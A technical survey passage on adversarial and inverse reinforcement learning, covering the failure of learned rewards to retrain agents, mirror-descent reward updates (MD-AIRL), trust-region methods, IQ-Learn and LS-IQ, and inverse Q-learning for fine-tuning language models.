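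Another possible explanation is that the entropies differed in effective strength. They list one $\lambda$ for each robot, between $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-4}$. On Ant, where $\lambda$ is $10^{-6}$, an expert with the widths in the table above would have a scaled reward at its mean of about 33 with $q=2$ and about 0.00002 with Shannon entropy. The Shannon runs were then almost unregularised, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the entropy's shape.

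When Jeon and colleagues trained new agents on the rewards learned for robots with continuous actions, the agents' divergence from the expert did not properly decrease. They attribute this to the unbounded densities of continuous policies, which they believe add variance to training, but they did not test this explanation.

It is plausible for $q=2$, given the numbers above, but weaker for Shannon entropy, where the reward depends on the logarithm of the density and stays in the tens. The small $\lambda$ may matter more there, because the part of the classifier's score that describes the expert's policy is proportional to $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 10^{-6}$, even a small error in fitting the log-ratio of occupancies would swamp that part. That would fit Bermuda World, where larger values of $\lambda$ gave better rewards.

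Two other features of the set-up could have contributed. Regularised actor-critic reuses old experience, as SAC does, and Zhang and colleagues later found that AIRL rewards learned with SAC transferred badly. Jeon and colleagues also subtracted a running average from the rewards to stabilise learning, arguing that a constant shift does not change the optimal policy. That is true when episodes never end, but Hopper, Walker and Ant episodes end when the robot falls, so the shift changes how much the agent gains by staying upright.

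### Later work on the retraining failure

*EvIL* (Sapora, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) found that the failure extends beyond RAIRL. On a suite of continuous-control tasks, rewards from modern adversarial methods consistently failed to produce strong agents from scratch, even in the environment where the demonstrations came from. GAIL's reward has no explicit density term, so large densities cannot fully explain the failure.

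Sapora and colleagues attribute the problem to the small policy updates of adversarial methods, which mean that the reward only has to guide the current policy. Fu and colleagues had observed the same weakness in AIRL. If this were the whole explanation, retraining should also have failed with discrete actions, yet it worked in Bermuda World. Late training may have covered most situations there because the world is two-dimensional and there were 1,000 demonstrations.

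To make retraining work, they combined an ensemble of reward models, random policy resets during training and a more stable loss. This brought retrained agents closer to the expert without solving a full reinforcement-learning problem in every round.

EvIL also addresses the speed of retraining. Potential shaping does not change IRL objectives, so they do not favour rewards that are easy to learn from. In principle, the ideal potential is the optimal value function, with which the agent needs to plan only one step ahead. In practice, a value network trained alongside a strong policy is probably accurate only in the states that policy visits, and a new agent initially visits other states. EvIL instead searches for the potential with an evolution strategy, which adds random noise to the potential's parameters, scores each variant by how efficiently agents retrain with it, and moves the parameters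 towards the better variants. The resulting potential outperformed the one taken from the value network.

*BC-IRL* also evaluates a reward by the policy it produces, and adjusts the reward so that this policy imitates the demonstrations more closely. Its success rate in difficult generalisation tests was more than twice that of baseline IRL methods.

Ant has remained difficult. *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* (2024) adds a penalty meant to keep the reward from relying on features that hold only in some demonstrations, then retrains SAC agents on the learned reward. The penalty helped in most settings, but with maximum-entropy IRL on Ant, none of the rewards compared got the robot to move.

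These three studies changed how the reward is trained and did not test RAIRL's Tsallis rewards, so they do not show whether the same remedies would work for $q=2$ with eight torques. *Robust Imitation via Mirror Descent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2022) kept the reward $t$ and used mirror descent to limit how much it changes in each round.

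## Mirror descent updates of the reward

RAIRL fits its reward to the latest estimate of how the expert differs from the learner. That estimate comes from samples and changes every round, so the policy can fit noise. Han and colleagues therefore move the reward only part of the way towards each new estimate. Their rule comes from mirror descent, a general method for minimising a function under constraints.

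### Mirror descent

Each step of ordinary gradient descent minimises a linear approximation of the cost plus a penalty on squared distance from the current point. This suits unconstrained numbers but not probabilities. For example, if a policy plays two actions with probabilities 0.95 and 0.05, a gradient step that adds 0.1 to the first and subtracts 0.1 from the second gives 1.05 and −0.05, which are not valid probabilities.

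Mirror descent, which Nemirovski and Yudin introduced in 1983, measures the distance with a Bregman divergence instead. For a cost $F$, a current point $w_k$ and a step size $\eta$, the next point is

$$w_{k+1}=\arg\min_w\Big\{\langle\nabla F(w_k),\,w\rangle+\tfrac1\eta D_\Omega(w\,\|\,w_k)\Big\}.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\nabla\Omega(w_{k+1})=\nabla\Omega(w_k)-\eta\,\nabla F(w_k),$$

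up to a constant that keeps the probabilities summing to one. The method thus converts the current point with $\nabla\Omega$, takes an ordinary gradient step in the new coordinates and converts back with $\nabla\Omega^*$. If $\Omega$ is half the squared length, the conversion changes nothing and mirror descent coincides with gradient descent, as *Variational Inference with Mixtures of Isotropic Gaussians* (2025) notes. For negative Shannon entropy, *Policy as Data* (2026) describes the new coordinates as the policy's logits, and the softmax converts them back. The step then multiplies each probability by an exponential factor and renormalises. In the example it gives 0.959 and 0.041.

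### A compromise between the learner and the estimated expert

Han and colleagues assume that, during training, an imitation algorithm has only a sequence of estimates $\hat\pi_1,\hat\pi_2,\dots$ of the expert's policy, which may never converge. In round $k$, the loss of a policy is its discounted Bregman divergence from the current estimate.

In one state, the gradient of that divergence at the learner's policy $\pi_k$ is $\nabla\Omega(\pi_k)-\nabla\Omega(\hat\pi_k)$. The linear term in the mirror descent problem then equals $D_\Omega(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi_k)-D_\Omega(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k)$ plus a constant, because both divergences contain $\Omega(\pi)$ and it cancels. Multiplying the whole problem by $\eta_k$ gives

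$$\pi_{k+1}=\arg\min_\pi\Big\{\eta_k\,D_\Omega(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi_k)+(1-\eta_k)\,D_\Omega(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k)\Big\}.$$

In the converted coordinates, the solution $\pi_{k+1}$ is a weighted average of the estimated expert policy and the learner's policy. The new reward is $t(s,a;\pi_{k+1})$, the RAIRL reward formula applied to $\pi_{k+1}$. An agent that fully optimises this reward arrives at $\pi_{k+1}$ rather than the estimated expert policy.

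Suppose the learner plays two actions 50–50, the estimated expert plays them 90–10, and $\eta=0.5$. With Shannon entropy, the log-odds of the first action are 0 for the learner and 2.20 for the estimate. Their average is 1.10, so its new probability is 0.75, and the reward gap between the actions is 1.10 instead of 2.20. With Tsallis entropy at $q=2$, the gradient is linear in the probabilities, so the update averages them directly and gives 0.70. A step size of 1 matches the estimate. A step size of 2 overshoots it, giving 0.988 under Shannon entropy.

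Smaller steps average out noise. If the errors in the estimates are independent from round to round, a constant step size leaves the learner with a fraction $\eta/(2-\eta)$ of their variance in the converted coordinates. This fraction is $1$ at $\eta=1$ and $1/9$ at $\eta=0.2$. At $\eta=2$, the learner's error changes sign every round and keeps growing.

Han and colleagues tested this with Gaussian policies in two dimensions. The learner started at the origin, the expert's mean was at (5, 3), and the noisy estimates came from a maximum-likelihood fit with a high learning rate. *Appendices for Robust Imitation via Mirror Descent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports the learner's divergence from the true expert after 100 steps, averaged over ten trials.

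| Step size | Shannon | Tsallis, q = 1.5 | Tsallis, q = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 throughout | no figure | 0.340 | 0.685 |
| 1 throughout | 0.086 | 0.222 | 0.112 |
| 0.5 throughout | 0.067 | 0.038 | 0.061 |
| 0.2 throughout | 0.011 | 1.212 | 0.018 |
| 1 falling to 0.1 | 0.007 | 0.017 | 0.021 |
| 1 falling to 0.01 | 0.015 | 0.021 | 0.033 |

Under Shannon entropy, reducing the step size from 1 to 0.2 cut the divergence to about an eighth, close to the predicted ninth. Reducing it to 0.5 lowered the divergence by less than predicted. In the last row, the step size is exactly $1/k$, so the learner is a plain average of all the estimates so far, including the poor early ones.

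Averaging cannot remove an error that recurs in every round. If every estimate is based on the same four demonstrations, the average will still reflect anything unrepresentative about them.

### The MD-AIRL algorithm

To use the update, an algorithm needs an explicit estimate of the expert's policy. Mirror descent adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (MD-AIRL) obtains one by splitting the classifier in two. The log-ratio of occupancies that RAIRL's classifier learns is the log-ratio of state frequencies plus the log-ratio of action probabilities. Han and colleagues give each part its own discriminator:

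$$D_1(s)=\sigma\big(c(s)\big),\qquad D_2(s,a)=\sigma\Big(c(s)+\ln\frac{\hat\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi(a\mid s)}\Big).$$

The first learns the score $c$ from states alone. The second keeps $c$ and the learner's policy $\pi$ fixed and trains only $\hat\pi$, which is a policy network. In the ideal case, $\hat\pi$ becomes the expert's policy. Each round then proceeds as follows:

1. Lower the step size, by letting $1/\eta$ grow linearly over training.
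2. Train $c$ and $\hat\pi$ by logistic regression on expert and learner samples.
3. Fit an intermediate policy $\bar\pi$ by minimising $\eta D_\Omega(\bar\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi)+(1-\eta)D_\Omega(\bar\pi\,\|\,\pi)$, averaged over states from both agents' trajectories.
4. Train the learner by regularised actor-critic, with regulariser $\lambda\Omega$ and reward $\lambda\,t(s,a;\bar\pi)+c(s)$.

The reward $t$ and the policy $\bar\pi$ share one network, as in RAIRL's density-based model, so converting between them requires no extra computation. Han and colleagues allow the torques in their Gaussian policies to be correlated, whereas Jeon and colleagues treated them as independent.

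The term $c(s)$ rewards states that the expert visits more often than the learner. Without it, the learner would match the intermediate policy in whatever states it happened to reach. In Han and colleagues' formulation, the learner minimises $\lambda$ times the expected divergence from $\bar\pi$ plus the KL divergence between the two agents' state frequencies. Like the similar equation for RAIRL, this formulation holds only for small policy steps.

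$\lambda$ was 0.01 on the simulated robots except Ant, where it was 0.001. The term $c$ adds 1 to the reward for a state that the expert visits 2.7 times as often as the learner does. Under Shannon entropy with $\lambda=0.01$, a tenfold difference in an action's probability changes the reward by only 0.023. Until the learner's state frequencies match the expert's, most of the Shannon reward therefore comes from an ordinary adversarial classifier, which the mirror descent step does not smooth. Han and colleagues acknowledge this mixture as an impurity in the learned reward.

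### What the convergence theorems guarantee

The theorems concern an idealised version in which the learner visits every state and solves each round's problem exactly. The policy it approaches, $\pi_*$, is the one for which $\nabla\Omega(\pi_*)$ equals the long-run average of $\nabla\Omega(\hat\pi_k)$. Han and colleagues prove three results:

- If the estimates never settle, the learner converges to $\pi_*$ on average if and only if the step sizes tend to zero and their sum is infinite. With $\eta_k=4/(k+1)$, the expected divergence from $\pi_*$ after $T$ rounds is $O(1/T)$.
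- If the estimates agree with an expert whose policy the learner can represent, an infinite sum is enough. A constant step size then shrinks the error geometrically.
- If the sum of the squared step sizes is also finite, the learner converges with probability one even when it cannot represent the expert's policy.

The step sizes sum to infinity, so the learner can move as far as it needs to, and they shrink, so late noise averages out. But $\pi_*$ need not be the expert's policy. Suppose the expert plays an action 80% of the time and the estimates of this probability alternate between 0.99 and 0.61. Their average is 0.80, which is also the limit with Tsallis entropy at $q=2$. With Shannon entropy, the updates average the log-odds instead, and the limit is 0.93.

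Han and colleagues also state an $O(1/T)$ bound on regret, the learner's average cost over all rounds minus that of the best fixed policy. This bound follows when the error shrinks geometrically. When the estimates keep changing, the excess cost in round $k$ falls as $1/k$ and its average over $T$ rounds falls as $(\ln T)/T$, so the general bound seems to need an extra logarithmic factor.

Even so, the rate is faster than usual for learning a reward online. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) also updates the reward by mirror descent and bounds its average regret after $n$ updates by $\sqrt{2\ln|\mathcal R|/n}$, where $|\mathcal R|$ is the number of candidate rewards. The loss there is linear in the reward, whereas a Bregman divergence curves upwards, which makes the faster rate possible. Both rates are in terms of the number of updates, so neither result shows how many demonstrations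 are enough.

### Where the assumptions fail

The proofs assume that the divergence is bounded and that $\nabla\Omega$ is Lipschitz, meaning that the gradient changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the policy. Both assumptions fail for Shannon entropy near zero probabilities. The slope of $\ln p$ is $1/p$, which grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero, and the KL divergence is infinite if the learner plays an action to which the estimate gives zero probability. Han and colleagues acknowledge such cases and suggest restricting the policy network so that discrete probabilities stay above zero and continuous policies do not become too narrow.

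With such restrictions the theorem applies, but its constants can be very large. With 1,000 actions, at least one has a probability of 0.001 or less, so the Lipschitz constant is at least 1,000. The proof's rate then applies only once the step size is below about 0.001. With Tsallis entropy at $q=2$ and finitely many actions, both assumptions hold without any restriction, and the step-size threshold is 0.5. For continuous actions, Han and colleagues keep each standard deviation above 0.01. With eight torques and $q=2$, this bounds the divergence at about $8\times10^{11}$.

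The experiments also did not follow the theorem's step-size schedule. In the bandit problems, the step size fell from 2 to 0.5, which by the formula above would still leave a third of the noise variance. On the robots, it fell from 1 to 0.1, or to 0.05 for Ant. Hopper trained for a million steps with an update every 1,000, and after those roughly 1,000 updates $4/(k+1)$ would have reached 0.004. These results therefore show how the method performs with moderate averaging and do not test the theorem.

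Gaussian policies cause a separate problem under Tsallis entropy. Suppose the learner and the estimated expert are normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and means 0 and 5, and let $\eta=0.1$. Under Shannon entropy, the intermediate policy is also normal, with mean 0.5. At $q=2$, the exact solution is a mixture with 90% of its probability around 0 and 10% around 5. A single Gaussian cannot represent that, and the best one of the same width has a mean of about 0.001, so the learner would hardly move. Something similar may explain the 1.212 in the table above, which was almost identical in all ten trials.

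### Experiments on imitation

Han and colleagues compared MD-AIRL with RAIRL's density-based model throughout. The bandit problems had 100, 1,000 or 10,000 actions and an expert with random softmax probabilities, and each sample contained only 16 actions. The figures (lower is better) are the final divergence from the expert multiplied by the number of actions, with standard deviations over five runs.

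| Regulariser and number of actions | RAIRL | MD-AIRL |
|---|---|---|
| Tsallis, q = 2, 100 | 0.21 ± 0.13 | 0.11 ± 0.04 |
| Tsallis, q = 2, 1,000 | 0.55 ± 0.13 | 0.24 ± 0.03 |
| Tsallis, q = 2, 10,000 | 4.95 ± 2.3 | 4.21 ± 0.2 |
| Shannon, 100 | 2.55 ± 1.59 | 2.28 ± 1.20 |
| Shannon, 1,000 | 140.3 ± 87.5 | 125.3 ± 61 |

MD-AIRL also had the lower mean with the exponential, cosine and sine regularisers at every size. The improvement at 1,000 actions with Tsallis entropy is large compared with the spread between runs, whereas the Shannon improvements are well within it. There is no Shannon result for 10,000 actions. The bandit results are the least confounded evidence for the update, because a bandit has only one state and the state discriminator has nothing to distinguish. MD-AIRL was worse than RAIRL early in training, which Han and colleagues attribute to the initial step size of 2.

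In the four-goal task, a point mass starts at the centre of a plane with a goal six units away in each compass direction. Exactly a quarter of the demonstrations went to each goal. MD-AIRL's learner spread its visits over the goals more evenly than RAIRL's. Han and colleagues also plotted the learned reward plus the learner's entropy term, and found that this surface flattened as the learner approached the expert. They see this as protection against sudden changes in the target. With Shannon entropy, though, the two action terms sum to $\ln(\bar\pi/\pi)$, which is zero everywhere once the learner matches the intermediate policy, so the surface can be flat even when the reward is not.

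The robot experiments used Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant, with 4 or 100 demonstrations and four values of $q$. MD-AIRL had higher average scores and lower variance in 30 of the 32 settings, and its training curves degraded less with only four demonstrations. These runs introduced the gradual reward update and the separate state discriminator together, so they do not show how much each contributed.

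Han and colleagues then added Gaussian noise to 100 demonstrations. At the higher noise level (scale 0.5), the Shannon version of MD-AIRL scored 4,284 on Ant against RAIRL's 3,778, and 3,253 on Walker2d against 2,451. The standard deviation on Walker2d was about 1,400 for both methods. The two methods differed by under 4% on Hopper and HalfCheetah.

All of these results measure how well the learner that trained alongside the reward imitates the expert. Neither the paper nor its appendices report training a new agent on the learned reward, the test that RAIRL's rewards failed on robots. MD-AIRL uses the same reward formula and the same regularised actor-critic, so there is little reason to expect a different outcome. It may even do worse, because with a final step size of 0.1, the intermediate policy gives a weight of 0.9 to the learner and 0.1 to the estimated expert. A new agent that optimised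 $t(s,a;\bar\pi)$ would therefore mostly reproduce the old learner, including any uncorrected mistakes.

### Gradual reward updates since 2025

*Provable Benefits of Regularization* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies mirror descent to the reward values themselves. Its objective has a KL penalty on the policy and a penalty on the squared reward, averaged over expert and learner data. The distance between successive rewards is their squared difference summed over all the data so far. The same change in the reward therefore incurs a larger penalty as data accumulate, so the steps shrink without a separate step-size schedule.

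The algorithm collects one new trajectory per episode and does not need a transition model. After $K$ episodes with $N$ demonstrations, the error is of order $1/K+1/N$ up to logarithmic factors, even if the expert acts randomly. The proof requires, among other things, a function class rich enough to contain every value function that arises in planning.

This error is a regularised gap between the averaged policy and the averaged reward. If it is small, the policy is nearly optimal for that reward once a quadratic term from the penalty is added. A new agent trained on the same reward in the same environment could then improve on the policy only slightly. MD-AIRL lacks this guarantee. The bound does not apply to ordinary return. Zhou and colleagues, whose paper is theoretical, cite a lower bound under which matching a random expert's return to within $\epsilon$ can take on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$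 demonstrations.

The initial reward also matters. In *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed methods that start from a cloned policy and a random reward. They proved a bound in which cloning reduces the error due to the initial policy but not the error due to the initial reward. This may explain why such policies often deteriorate early in adversarial training. To address this, they initialise the reward to the logarithm of the cloned policy, which is $t$ for Shannon entropy.

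Other recent methods limit the change in the reward in order to guarantee progress. *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (2025) keeps each new reward close enough to the old one that the likelihood of the demonstrations cannot fall. Diwan, Tateo and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Region Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a weighted average much like Han and colleagues':

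$$r\leftarrow(1-\epsilon)\,r+\epsilon\,\beta\,\ln\frac{d_E(s,a)}{d_\pi(s,a)},$$

where $\beta$ sets the weight on matching the expert relative to entropy. The learner then improves its policy on the new reward, but only within a fixed KL distance of the old policy, so it is not yet optimal for that reward. Diwan and colleagues prove that it is exactly optimal for a smaller reward step, of size $\epsilon/(1+m)$, where $m$ is the multiplier on the KL constraint. The reason is that the constraint mixes the logarithm of the old policy into the reward, and up to shaping that logarithm is the old reward. If $\epsilon=0.5$ and $m=4$, the algorithm goes back and takes a reward step of 0.1.

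If the density ratios and policy steps are exact, the policy is optimal for the current reward after every round, and the reward does not depend on a partly trained learner. On several difficult control tasks, the method's aggregate score was 2.4 times that of the best earlier imitation methods.

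## Inverse Q-learning: learning one value function in place of a reward and a policy

Adversarial methods keep the reward and the policy separate, and much of their design serves to stop one from learning too far ahead of the other. *IQ-Learn* (Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021) instead trains a single function, the action value $Q$. The softmax of $Q$ gives the policy, and rearranging the soft Bellman equation gives the reward.

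### From two unknowns to one

For any policy $\pi$, let $V^\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)-\ln\pi(a\mid s)]$. The inverse soft Bellman operator is

$$(\mathcal T^\pi Q)(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[V^\pi(s')\big].$$

The inverse Bellman operator turns a value function into the reward that would produce it. For a fixed policy, each $Q$ corresponds to exactly one reward, and vice versa, because with discounting a policy has only one value function for a given reward. Searching over $Q$ is therefore equivalent to searching over rewards. When $\pi$ is the softmax of $Q$, the operator is the formula that Geist and colleagues had derived for a reward compatible with a given policy. They started from a known expert policy, whereas IQ-Learn has to learn $Q$ from demonstrations.

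The starting point is the usual min-max problem with Shannon entropy and a reward regulariser:

$$\max_r\min_\pi\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{d_E}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{d_\pi}[r]-H(\pi)-\psi(r)\Big\}.$$

Substitute $r=\mathcal T^\pi Q$. The learner's reward plus its entropy becomes the average of $V^\pi(s)-\gamma V^\pi(s')$ along its own trajectories. In that sum, each state's value appears once with a plus sign and once, a step earlier, with a minus sign, so everything cancels except the starting state:

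$$\mathbb{E}_{d_\pi}[r]+H(\pi)=(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\big[V^\pi(s_0)\big].$$

The objective no longer contains an average over the learner's behaviour. Leaving $\psi$ aside, it decreases as $V^\pi$ increases, so the minimising policy is the one that maximises $V^\pi$ in every state. That policy is the softmax of $Q$, and $V^\pi$ becomes the log-sum-exp $V(s)=\ln\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$. This solves the inner minimisation, leaving only a maximisation over $Q$.

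The same cancellation works along the expert's trajectories, which allows one more step:

$$\max_Q\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{d_E}\big[Q(s,a)-V(s)\big]-\psi(r_Q)\Big\},\qquad r_Q(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')].$$

Since $Q-V$ is the log-probability of the expert's action under the softmax policy, the first term is the behavioural-cloning objective. Without the reward penalty $\psi$, IQ-Learn would be behavioural cloning. The transition dynamics affect the objective only through this penalty.

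With another policy regulariser, the conjugate $\Omega^*(Q(s,\cdot))$ would take the place of the log-sum-exp, but Garg and colleagues worked only with Shannon entropy.

### The chi-squared penalty

Garg and colleagues consider penalties averaged over the expert's state-action pairs. Their main choice is the squared reward, $\psi(r)=c\,\mathbb{E}_{d_E}[r^2]$, which gives the loss

$$\mathcal L(Q)=-\mathbb{E}_{d_E}\big[Q(s,a)-V(s)\big]+c\,\mathbb{E}_{d_E}\Big[\big(Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}V(s')\big)^2\Big].$$

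To see which distance this implies, hold the learner's policy fixed and maximise over the reward one pair at a time. The best reward is

$$r(s,a)=\frac{1}{2c}\Big(1-\frac{d_\pi(s,a)}{d_E(s,a)}\Big),$$

and substituting it back gives $\tfrac{1}{4c}\sum(d_\pi-d_E)^2/d_E$, a multiple of the chi-squared divergence between the two occupancies. The learner minimises this divergence minus its entropy. A large $c$ therefore makes the learner more random than the expert, and a small $c$ brings it closer. Other penalties give other distances. Capping the size of the reward gives total variation, and requiring the reward to be smooth gives the Wasserstein distance.

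The formula also shows that the reward is fragile, because it equals the small mismatch left at the end of training, divided by $2c$. If the match were exact, the reward would be zero everywhere.

As $c$ shrinks, the learner approaches the expert, and the penalty serves only to select the compatible reward with the smallest mean square on expert data. In the earlier two-state example, the true rewards were $\theta=1$ for being in state 1 and $w=0$ for choosing to move there, but the demonstrations fix only the sum $0.9\,\theta+w=0.9$. The squared penalty selects $\theta=0.42$ and $w=0.52$ (and shifts all rewards so that they average zero), because spreading the reward over two features lowers its mean square.

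Kang notes that such a choice does not identify the true reward. In *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025) use a least-squares rule of the same kind and describe it as choosing one reward from the set of compatible rewards.

When transitions are random, the loss is hard to estimate from demonstrations because it squares an expectation over next states, and each step of a demonstration contains only one next state. Squaring $Q-\gamma V(s')$ with that single sample overstates the penalty on average by $c\gamma^2$ times the variance of $V(s')$, which tends to make the learned values too flat.

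### Exact values with discrete actions, an actor with continuous ones

With finitely many actions, a network outputs $Q(s,a)$ for every action at once, so $V(s)$ can be computed exactly as the log-sum-exp of those outputs. Each iteration is one gradient step on the loss. Garg and colleagues report that the method adds fewer than 15 lines of code to a standard Q-learning implementation.

Estimating the term $(1-\gamma)\mathbb{E}[V(s_0)]$ from starting states alone led to overfitting, so there are two other ways to estimate it. The offline version averages $V(s)-\gamma V(s')$ over expert transitions, which gives the loss above. The online version averages the same quantity over an equal mixture of expert and learner transitions, so the learner has to act in the environment.

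With continuous actions, IQ-Learn estimates $V$ from a separate policy network, the actor, as soft actor-critic does. It alternates two steps:

1. Hold the actor $\pi$ fixed and improve $Q$, using $V^\pi(s)\approx Q(s,a)-\ln\pi(a\mid s)$ with $a$ sampled from the actor.
2. Hold $Q$ fixed and move the actor towards the softmax of $Q$ with the soft actor-critic update.

The estimate falls short by the KL divergence from the actor to the softmax policy, so the recovered $r(s,a)$ is too high by $\gamma$ times the expected divergence in the next state. If two well-separated torques are equally good in some state and a Gaussian actor covers only one of them, the divergence there is about $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. When $\gamma$ is close to 1, the recovered reward for every action leading to that state is too high by about the same amount.

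The error also weakens the optimisation. With an exact $V$, raising $Q$ at the expert's action also raises $V$, which limits the gain in the objective. When $V^\pi$ is estimated from an actor's samples, it does not rise until the actor samples near that action, so $Q$ can develop a narrow spike at each expert action that improves the objective without improving the policy. Only the reward penalty limits these spikes.

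Garg and colleagues prove that the problem has a unique saddle point and argue that training converges to it with enough actor updates. The analysis assumes finite states and actions and a policy class that contains every softmax policy, which a class of Gaussian actors does not. Even in the finite case, the objective is well behaved only where the reward stays below $1/(2c)$. Above that level, raising the reward increases the squared penalty more than the gain. The optimal reward is below this level, but the reward implied by a network may exceed it during training.

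### What IQ-Learn achieved in 2021

The offline tests used three small tasks with discrete actions (CartPole, Acrobot and LunarLander) and 1 to 15 demonstrations with most of their steps removed. One demonstration was enough for expert performance on Acrobot and nearly enough on CartPole. Setting $\gamma$ to zero removes the next state from the loss. On CartPole, this made training unstable and the score decayed.

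Garg and colleagues tested online learning with continuous actions on simulated robots, using a single demonstration. ValueDICE, one comparison method, also learns a $Q$-function but trains its policy adversarially.

| Robot | GAIL | ValueDICE | IQ-Learn | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,253 | 3,312 | 3,546 | 3,533 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,080 | 3,836 | 5,077 | 5,098 |
| Walker | 4,014 | 3,843 | 5,134 | 5,275 |
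| Ant | 2,299 | 1,806 | 4,363 | 4,700 |
| Humanoid | 233 | 645 | 5,227 | 5,313 |

IQ-Learn's most notable result was on Humanoid, where it scored 5,288 with ten demonstrations, compared with 2,057 for behavioural cloning. On Atari games, which have discrete actions and image inputs, IQ-Learn with 20 demonstrations scored 19 on Pong (expert 21), 320 on Breakout (expert 376) and 3,025 on BeamRider (expert 4,295). GAIL and ValueDICE stayed close to random play on these games after a million steps.

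In a toy problem, using the environment's dynamics helps the learner recover from a state missing from the expert's single demonstration. Random transitions sometimes put the learner in that state, and one action leads back to a state the expert visited. Behavioural cloning scored 54 out of 100 and online IQ-Learn scored 100. Penalising the squared reward on the learner's own transitions can produce this result, because the penalty pulls $Q(s,a)$ towards $\gamma V(s')$. The action that leads back to the expert's states therefore gets a high value too.

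The total reward IQ-Learn recovered over an episode had a correlation with the true total of 0.99 on Hopper, 0.86 on HalfCheetah and 0.67 on Pong. On a small grid, IQ-Learn recovered rewards similar to those of maximum entropy IRL in about a third of the time. Both comparisons used the same dynamics as training.

### LS-IQ: bounding the reward

The continuous-control code did not quite follow the theory. Penalising the reward only on expert data was unstable with continuous actions, so Garg and colleagues also penalised it on the learner's data. Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues (2023), in *LS-IQ*, worked out what that change does. With equal weights, the regulariser is

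$$\psi(r)=\tfrac c2\,\mathbb{E}_{d_E}[r^2]+\tfrac c2\,\mathbb{E}_{d_\pi}[r^2],$$

and the best reward for a fixed learner becomes

$$r(s,a)=\frac1c\cdot\frac{d_E(s,a)-d_\pi(s,a)}{d_E(s,a)+d_\pi(s,a)},$$

which always lies between $-1/c$ and $1/c$. Take $c=0.5$ and an action the learner uses 100 times as often as the expert. The expert-only penalty assigns it a reward of −99, and the mixture assigns −1.96. If the expert never uses the action, the expert-only reward has no lower limit, while the mixture gives −2. The learner now minimises a chi-squared divergence between the expert and an equal mixture of expert and learner, which is bounded too.

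Completing the square turns the objective, up to the entropy term, into a least-squares regression of $Q$'s implied reward onto fixed targets of $+1/c$ for expert transitions and $-1/c$ for the learner's. This is close to soft Q imitation learning (SQIL), an earlier method that assigns a reward of 1 to expert transitions and 0 to the learner's. The penalty coefficient $c$ therefore sets the scale of every value in the network.

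Al-Hafez and colleagues used this reading to trace several instabilities and fix them:

- Value targets can explode, because nothing keeps a network's estimates in the feasible range. With $c=0.5$ and $\gamma=0.99$ the rewards are ±2, so no value can lie outside ±200, and LS-IQ clips its targets there.
- On cyclic tasks such as running, demonstrations never reach an end that would pin down the scale of $Q$. LS-IQ trains $Q$ on expert data towards the constant 200 instead of towards an estimate of the next value.
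- IQ-Learn gives terminal states a value of zero, which biases the agent for or against ending an episode. LS-IQ computes their value from the fixed rewards.
- The new penalty depends on the policy, so the softmax of $Q$ is no longer the exact best response. A further network can correct for this.

In an ablation on Humanoid without the terminal-state correction, the values of actions that led to a fall averaged between −2 and −6 instead of −200, and some runs failed to learn. Removing clipping as well made the values explode in some runs, although a few of those still performed reasonably. The correction for the policy-dependent penalty had little effect. The constant expert target helped most but has the least theoretical support. Al-Hafez and colleagues say that it biases the solution and that their justification for it is only intuitive.

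LS-IQ matched or beat GAIL, SQIL and IQ-Learn on five standard robots and a simulated Atlas humanoid with ten active joints. One of IQ-Learn's two published variants did poorly on Hopper, Walker and Atlas in these runs, so the scores in the table above depend on implementation choices. LS-IQ also worked without the expert's actions, by training a model on the learner's data to predict which action led from one state to the next.

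These results concern imitation, but the constant target makes reward recovery worse. If every expert action has a value of 200, the implied reward is 2 throughout the demonstrations and no longer distinguishes the expert's better moments from its worse ones.

Later control work has kept both the implicit reward and the stabilising measures. *RAPID* (2025) uses LS-IQ, including its clipping and its treatment of terminal states, to fly a drone at high speed from camera images. *RIZE* (2025) replaces IQ-Learn's fixed squared penalty with an adaptive one. For discrete problems, *DO-IQS* (2025) adapts inverse Q-learning to optimal stopping from logged data, and *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) uses IQ-Learn as its representative method for learning a placement task from expert trajectories.

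### Tokens as actions

Text generation suits inverse Q-learning unusually well. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the transition appends that token to the text, so the next state is known exactly. The vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, but a language model already computes a score for each. Those scores serve as $Q$ and their log-sum-exp is $V$, so no actor is necessary.

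Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, rewrote IQ-Learn's offline loss for this setting as

$$\mathbb{E}_{d_E}\Big[-\ln\pi(a\mid s)+c\,\big(V(s)+\ln\pi(a\mid s)-\gamma V(s')\big)^2\Big].$$

The first term is ordinary next-token training. The second is the squared implied reward, since $V+\ln\pi=Q$. Setting $c$ to zero recovers standard fine-tuning.

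Researchers fine-tuned T5 models of 250 million to 3 billion parameters, and a small PaLM 2 model, on summarisation, school mathematics and translation. Inverse Q-learning gave small gains in task performance over standard fine-tuning and larger gains in the diversity of the outputs. On the smallest subsets of the summarisation data, standard fine-tuning overfitted and inverse Q-learning did not. Each inverse Q-learning update took 196 milliseconds on the smallest T5, compared with 189 for standard fine-tuning, and 1,355 milliseconds on the largest, compared with 1,031. GAIL took more than twice as long as standard fine-tuning on the smallest model and was very hard to stabilise on PaLM 2.

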